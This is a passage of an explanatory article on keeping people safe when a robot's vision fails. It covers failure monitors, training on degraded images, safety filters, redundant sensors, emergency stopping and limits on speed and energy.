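π is the share of rollouts that fail, D the share of failures the monitor detects, and F the share of successful rollouts that set off a false alarm. Suppose the cup robot makes 200 attempts a day and fails in 10. A monitor that detects 80% of failures with a 10% false-alarm rate would catch 8 of them and raise 19 false alarms, so only 30% of its alarms would be right. People in the kitchen might soon start ignoring it.

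Because failures are rare, the share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. Cutting that rate to 1% would make about 80% of alarms correct if the monitor still caught 8 failures, but a stricter threshold usually catches fewer. Running several monitors together covers more kinds of fault, but their false alarms add up. Two monitors, each with a 5% limit on false alarms, can together raise false alarms in up to 10% of successful rollouts.

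Podolinsky and colleagues also measured how many failures detectors caught by the time the robot made its mistake, at false-alarm rates of up to 40%. On their scale, 100 is perfect, and a detector that flagged failures no more often than successes would score 20. To improve early detection, they trained their own detector on only the part of each failed run before the mistake. With a real robot, it scored 48 on familiar tasks but only 26 on new ones, and the SAFE-style detector scored 45 and 25. An AI model labelled the time of each mistake from video, which adds some error to the scores. Even so, these detectors gave little early warning when a real robot did an unfamiliar task.

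A monitor can also miss danger because it is designed to detect task failure. *SAFE*, Xu and colleagues, and Podolinsky and colleagues all judge their detectors by whether the robot completed its task. If the arm knocked someone's hand but the robot still finished the task, the rollout would count as a success and an alarm just before the contact would count as false. A developer who wants a safety monitor has to label collisions, drops and hard presses in the training data, including those in rollouts where the robot finished the task.

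## What can keep people safe when the robot's vision fails?

A monitor can raise an alarm when a robot's view is poor, but the robot still needs a safe way to respond, and some failures raise no alarm. Engineers can train the policy on worse images, check each movement before the motors carry it out, add sensors that don't depend on the cameras, and decide in advance what the robot does when it can't continue. The main reason to combine these protections is that each has a different weak point.

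### Training on worse images

In domain randomisation, developers randomly vary features of the training scenes, such as lamp brightness, table colour, camera position and image noise. The robot's policy then has to rely on features that stay the same, such as a cup's shape, and a real kitchen may fall within the range of variation it was trained on.

However, random variation in training doesn't always help. In *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested the VLA π0 in simulation under 17 kinds of disturbance to the images, the scene, the instructions or the robot's movements. They compared it with a copy trained on randomly chosen disturbances and with their own method, also called RobustVLA. The table gives success rates in percent.

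| Disturbance | π0 | Random disturbances in training | RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0 | 94.8 | 95.5 |
| Image noise | 51.4 | 64.1 | 93.8 |
| Dead pixels | 20.8 | 54.5 | 93.8 |
| Altered colours | 61.7 | 54.0 | 69.5 |
| Changed lighting | 94.3 | 89.0 | 95.6 |
| Irrelevant objects | 93.1 | 80.8 | 94.2 |
| External force on the robot | 37.1 | 31.9 | 40.8 |
| Average of all 17 | 62.6 | 61.8 | 76.6 |

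Training with random disturbances helped the policy handle noise and dead pixels but made it perform worse in changed light and among irrelevant objects. Guo and colleagues suspect that the policy adapted to a few easy disturbances and not to the others.

RobustVLA chooses a disturbance for each training step by picking the one with the highest score:

rᵢ + α√(log n / nᵢ)

Here rᵢ is how much disturbance i currently increases the model's error, n is the number of training steps so far, and nᵢ is how often the method has used that disturbance. The score is high for disturbances that greatly increase the error and for ones the method has rarely tried, and α sets the balance between the two. The policy then learns to output the same movement with the disturbed input as with the normal one. Training also adds small errors, chosen to be as harmful as possible, to the demonstrated movements.

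In tests where a real robot arm picked up a bowl under various disturbances, π0 succeeded in 37.5% of trials after training on 25 demonstrations and 65% after training on 100. RobustVLA succeeded in 92.5% and 95% with the same numbers of demonstrations, so extra demonstrations alone did not raise π0 to RobustVLA's success rate.

These results measure task success but not whether the robot touched anything it shouldn't have. The blackout experiments showed that training for bad images can increase contact. RobustVLA also assumes that the right movement stays the same however bad the image gets. That is reasonable for a few dead pixels, but if noise hides whether a hand is on the table, the robot should slow down, and this training would teach it to carry on.

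### Filtering unsafe commands

A safety filter checks the policy's commands and alters or blocks those that would break a limit. Many filters use a control barrier function, h, which measures how much safety margin is left. It is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For a hot kettle, h could be the gripper's distance from the kettle minus 5 centimetres. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

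dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is how fast the margin changes and α is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what remains. If α is 2 per second, a gripper with 20 centimetres of margin may approach at up to 40 centimetres a second, and one with 5 centimetres left at up to 10. At zero it may not come any closer.

The filter picks the allowed command closest to the policy's own, so it leaves safe commands unchanged and often steers the robot around an obstacle it would have hit. A robot that starts with a positive margin will keep one as long as the filter's map places the obstacle correctly and the motors follow the command accurately.

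Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, apply this to a whole robot arm and whatever it is holding. Their software maps the occupied space from depth data and solves Poisson's equation in the free space around it:

∇²h = f, with f < 0 in free space and h = 0 on every obstacle surface

The solution varies smoothly and is positive everywhere between the obstacles, so it can serve as the safety margin. The filter then enforces the inequality at hundreds of points on the arm and the held object.

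π0.5 was tested in 1,600 rollouts per method on SafeLIBERO, which adds obstacles to the LIBERO tasks. An earlier filter, VLSA, protected only the gripper.

| Method | Avoided collisions | Completed the task | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 without a filter | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| VLSA | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| VLPSA | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

VLPSA collided about a third as often as VLSA but completed fewer tasks, so the two finished tasks without a collision about equally often. When VLPSA didn't protect the held object, it avoided collisions in only 76.7% of rollouts, far less often than with that protection.

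Wilkinson and colleagues also ran the filter on a real arm, with a map built from two lidars and two stereo cameras. In one continuous trial, the arm put a banana in a bowl twice while a person and a ball kept entering its workspace, and the safety margin stayed positive. The trial shows that the system can run fast enough on real hardware, but they don't report a collision rate for the real arm.

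*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) uses a simpler map, with five ellipsoids for the gripper, wrist and forearm and a sixth for a single hazard. Software fits the hazard's ellipsoid from colour and depth images at the start, then shifts it as the hazard moves across the picture. In simulation, the share of rollouts in which the hazard moved by more than a millimetre fell from 66% to 27%. Counting only rollouts with recorded contact, it fell from 54% to 13%.

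A small real robot arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 rollouts with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed the task in 11 rollouts with the filter and 13 without it. The drop in contacts is unlikely to be chance, though 16 rollouts give only a rough idea of its size. The elbow and upper arm had no protection.

Filters can also restrain a human operator. In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026), an operator deliberately moved a humanoid towards the wrong switch 12 times, and the robot never accidentally touched that switch. By the earlier formula, the failure rate could still be as high as about 22%.

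### When the policy and the filter share a blind spot

A filter can keep the robot away only from obstacles on its map. If the policy misses a pane of glass because of faulty sensor data, a filter that uses the same sensors will probably miss it too. The arm can then hit the glass even though the filter's inequality is satisfied.

Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees depend on a map that never underestimates the obstacles. Their software for the real arm marks a small cube of space as empty when the sensors report surfaces well beyond it. A clear drinking glass often produces that reading, so the software could mark the glass as empty space. They did not test it with glass, so how often this would happen is unknown.

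In the real trials by Agarwal and Raghunathan, the policy and the filter shared one external camera, which supplied images to the policy and both colour and depth to the filter. The policy also had a wrist camera, but the filter had no other source. Turning off the lights could therefore degrade the policy's view and the filter's tracking at the same time.

A learned filter that works directly from images has the same problem. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), poor results came mainly from a camera view without depth. When the arm overlapped an obstacle in the image, the filter could not reliably determine whether they were touching or one was behind the other. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) lists similar problems with a filter that builds obstacle shapes from points in space. Noise can make an object appear too small, and occlusion can make the tracker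 follow the wrong object.

A safety filter can still reduce harm when its map is moderately wrong. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) tested a filter with distances that were off by 20 millimetres, twice its safety margin. The hazard rate was 9.4%, compared with 26.9% without a filter. Agarwal and Raghunathan found that a filter kept 73% of its reduction in collisions when the ellipsoid representing the hazard was misplaced by 5 centimetres. But it kept only 28% when the hazard itself moved 5 centimetres and the filter continued to use the old position.

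All of those tests gave the filter an obstacle in roughly the right place. A missing or misidentified obstacle is worse than a slightly misplaced one. In 6 of 624 simulated rollouts, the same wrong description led Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter to guard a different object.

The filter has another weakness that would matter near people. When it can't find a command that satisfies all the limits, it lets the policy's original command through. A commercial robot would need a safer default and some way to detect obstacles that its cameras miss.

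### Two sensors are not always twice as safe

*Milo, a Fully Autonomous Indoor/Outdoor Robotic Guide Dog* (2026) gives an example of separate sensing. The robot's navigation map leaves out obstacles in the camera's blind spots along its sides, so a second program checks the raw lidar points. This program slows the robot as an obstacle gets closer and stops it at a set distance, regardless of the navigation policy's commands.

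The benefit of a second sensor depends on how often both fail together. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss one person in 1,000. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same person only once in a million encounters. But if a share β of the misses has a cause that affects both sensors, the chance of a double miss is about

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

where p is the chance that one sensor misses. Engineers call this common-cause failure.

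| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | Both sensors miss one person in about |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 91,000 |
| 10% | 9,900 |
| 50% | 2,000 |
| 100% | 1,000 |

If a tenth of the misses have a common cause, both sensors are about 100 times as likely to miss together as they would be if their misses were independent. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses 10% as a cautious figure for duplicated safety hardware. That figure is meant for component faults, and the share could be much higher for two identical cameras in the same fog.

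This can happen even when the sensors aren't connected. Suppose fog is present 1% of the time, each sensor misses 10% of people in fog, and neither misses anyone in clear air. Each sensor's overall miss rate is one in 1,000, as before. Even if their errors in fog are unrelated, one person in 10,000 is missed by both.

Adding a second type of sensor helps only if it works where the first fails. Radar can support a camera in fog, and ultrasound can detect glass that cameras and lidar both miss. Adding lidar to a camera helps much less at a glass door. An event camera works in dimmer light than an ordinary camera, but it can also make errors around glass.

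Bumpers and touch sensors have few of these weaknesses, because they work in the dark and on transparent surfaces. But they protect people only when the robot is slow and light enough for contact to be harmless.

Engineers also have to decide what the robot does when two sensors disagree. Stopping when either sensor detects a person misses the fewest people, but the robot also stops for both sensors' false alarms. Requiring both to agree reduces false alarms but nearly doubles the rate of missed people in this example, to about one in 500.

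### Cameras alone, or several kinds of sensor?

Makers of self-driving cars disagree about whether extra sensors are worth having. Waymo combines cameras, lidar and radar. Tesla dropped radar in 2021 and ultrasonic sensors in 2022, according to Electrek (2026). *Seeing Like a Sedan*, an essay in Asterisk, describes Tesla's resulting system, in which a neural network uses video from eight cameras to identify objects, estimate their size and plan the car's path.

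Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argues that radar and lidar make a car less safe. In a statement quoted by Electrek (2025), he blames "sensor contention", the problem of deciding which sensor to trust when they disagree. Supporters of camera-only driving also cite the cost of lidar and the fact that people drive with their eyes.

In remarks quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short*, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, calls cameras a reasonable choice for a driver-assistance product or for roughly matching human performance. But he argues that with weak sensors, safety stops improving too early for a car meant to drive itself far more safely than a person. He also says that Waymo's sensors complement each other rather than act as backups, and that a leaf can block a camera. Waymo has built six generations of hardware, each much cheaper than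 the last.

There is little public evidence on either side. Fortune (2025) describes videos that Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai presented, in which lidar detected people about to enter the road sooner than the cameras did. The videos show that lidar can help, but because Waymo chose them, they don't show how often it helps or whether better camera software would have detected the same people.

Musk is right that disagreement between systems is an engineering problem, as Uber found with Volvo's emergency braking. Removing a sensor ends the disagreement, but the car still has to detect the person in the road. Dropping radar also did not clearly end Tesla's phantom braking.

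The case for a second type of sensor is stronger for robots that work close to people than for cars. These robots usually move slowly, so a needless stop does little harm, whereas a needless stop on a motorway can cause a crash. This makes the rule "stop if either sensor detects someone" easier to accept for robots.

### Slowing down, looking again and asking

When a robot's view gets worse, the simplest response is to slow down. It should always be able to stop within the distance it can see clearly, d:

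vt + v²/2a ≤ d

A mobile robot that starts braking after 0.3 seconds and slows at 2 m/s² can travel at up to about 2.3 m/s and still stop within 2 metres. If dust cuts its clear view from 2 metres to half a metre, the limit falls to about 0.9 m/s. The limit must be lower still if someone may be walking towards the robot.

The robot can also try to get a better view. In *Active Visual Perception*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) define active perception as choosing an action partly for what it will reveal. A robot might lengthen its camera's exposure, refocus, move the camera to the side or push an object out of the way. They warn that a promising viewpoint can turn out to be unreachable, unsafe or uninformative.

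Moving closer is risky because the arm has to enter space the robot can't see. Suppose a robot lowers its wrist camera to find out whether a dark shape is a cup or a hand. If it is a hand, the robot may hit it on the way down, and each centimetre of approach leaves less room to stop. It is safer to first try changes that need no movement, such as a longer exposure or an extra lamp. If those don't help, the robot can back away slowly and look again from there.

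A second look doesn't always show a robot whether a movement is safe. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, imagine a robot that has to move a desk lamp whose cord may be caught round the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm could pull the pitcher off the table without coming near it. They suggest that if the robot can't see where the cord runs, it should look from another viewpoint or ask the user before moving the lamp.

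A person in the room can check the cord directly, but a remote helper may see only the same dark image as the robot. Either may take a while to answer, so the robot needs to wait in a position it can hold safely. If it asks too often, people will start saying yes without looking.

### When stopping is dangerous

An empty robot arm with its brakes on is usually safe, but Tsai and colleagues point out that braking hard can spill a hot drink, letting go of an object can hurt someone, and freezing in place can make a robot lose its balance. They argue that a robot should be able to keep meeting its safety requirements when it abandons its task, for instance by putting the drink down before it does anything else.

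Hynninen and Kyrki (2026), in *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots*, measured this trade-off with a real robot arm and an open container of water. Their controller predicts how the water will move and keeps its surface within about 5 degrees of its resting angle relative to the container. Starting from about half a metre a second, with the water 6 centimetres deep, a version that ignored the water stopped in 0.72 seconds and the surface tilted by 26 degrees. Their controller took 0.99 seconds and kept the tilt to 5 degrees.

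A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers about 43 centimetres in those extra 0.27 seconds. A gentle stop therefore has to begin earlier, which is difficult when poor vision delays detection. The gentle stop took no longer than the ordinary one when it began from a different part of the arm's path, so the extra time depends on the movement. The method also assumes that the arm may move in any direction while stopping, which could be dangerous if the robot hasn't detected everyone nearby.

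A two-legged robot has to keep its balance while it stops. Ding and colleagues, who work for Siemens, put a small humanoid in a 3 by 1.5 metre work cell with a certified light curtain across the open side. Crossing the beams sends the robot a wireless command to stop walking and stand still. If the robot is mid-step, it first has to put its foot down.

They estimate that the whole process takes up to about 1.1 seconds, almost all of it for the robot's stopping movement. A person walking at 1.6 m/s would cover nearly 1.8 metres in that time, more than the width of the cell. The team cut the communications in 12 trials, and the robot came to a stable stand within 1.3 seconds every time. But they don't claim a safety rating for the complete system, because the balancing program and the computer it runs on aren't safety-rated.

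An emergency stop can also cause a collision. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) simulated emergency stops at many moments while a humanoid moved an object from a conveyor. About 28% of the stops ended badly, typically because the upper body hit something as the robot moved into its standard stopping pose. The stopping program had been trained without regard to the robot's surroundings.

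The team trained a monitor to recognise in advance the moments when stopping the robot would go wrong. On data from five new runs of a real robot, it flagged 94% of those moments, but also 30% of the safe ones. The team judged whether a stop would have gone wrong by simulating it. The system used three cameras to locate the robot, so a vision failure could affect the monitor too.

A self-driving car faces a similar problem in a live traffic lane, where stopping makes the car an obstacle. Sun and colleagues give pulling over to the roadside as an example of a minimum-risk condition, a state in which the remaining danger is acceptable. Pulling over takes several more seconds, so a car that has lost its main view needs another sensor to guide it, or enough recent information to make the manoeuvre slowly.

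### Limits that work whatever the robot sees

Limits on speed, force and weight protect people even when every camera has failed and no alarm has sounded. The energy of a moving object is ½mv², so slowing down is especially effective. An arm and load with a moving mass of 5 kilograms carry 2.5 joules at 1 m/s but only 0.16 joules at 0.25 m/s. Padding and rounded edges also help by spreading the force of an impact.

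The motor controller has to enforce these limits separately from the policy, because when vision fails, the policy may command the movement the limits are meant to prevent. Such limits may explain why a frozen image caused less violent movement on Suh and colleagues' real arm than in simulation.

Besides a speed limit, the robot needs a force limit and a way to release a trapped hand, because even a slow arm can pin a hand against the table and keep pressing. Neither limit makes a knife or a pot of boiling water safe to carry past someone.

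Planning can reduce the harm a robot does when it suddenly fails. *Failing Gracefully* (2026) describes a method that estimates, at each moment, the consequences of a sudden failure and favours movements that would make them less severe. For example, a robot that carries coffee low over the table, and never over anyone's lap, will do less damage if it drops the cup.

A humanoid's weight is harder to deal with, because a fall releases energy however slowly the robot was moving. A fall that lowers a 40-kilogram humanoid's centre of mass by half a metre releases about 200 joules, more than 1,000 times the energy of the slow arm above. Making the robot lighter or shorter reduces that energy, and a barrier can keep people out of the area where it might land.
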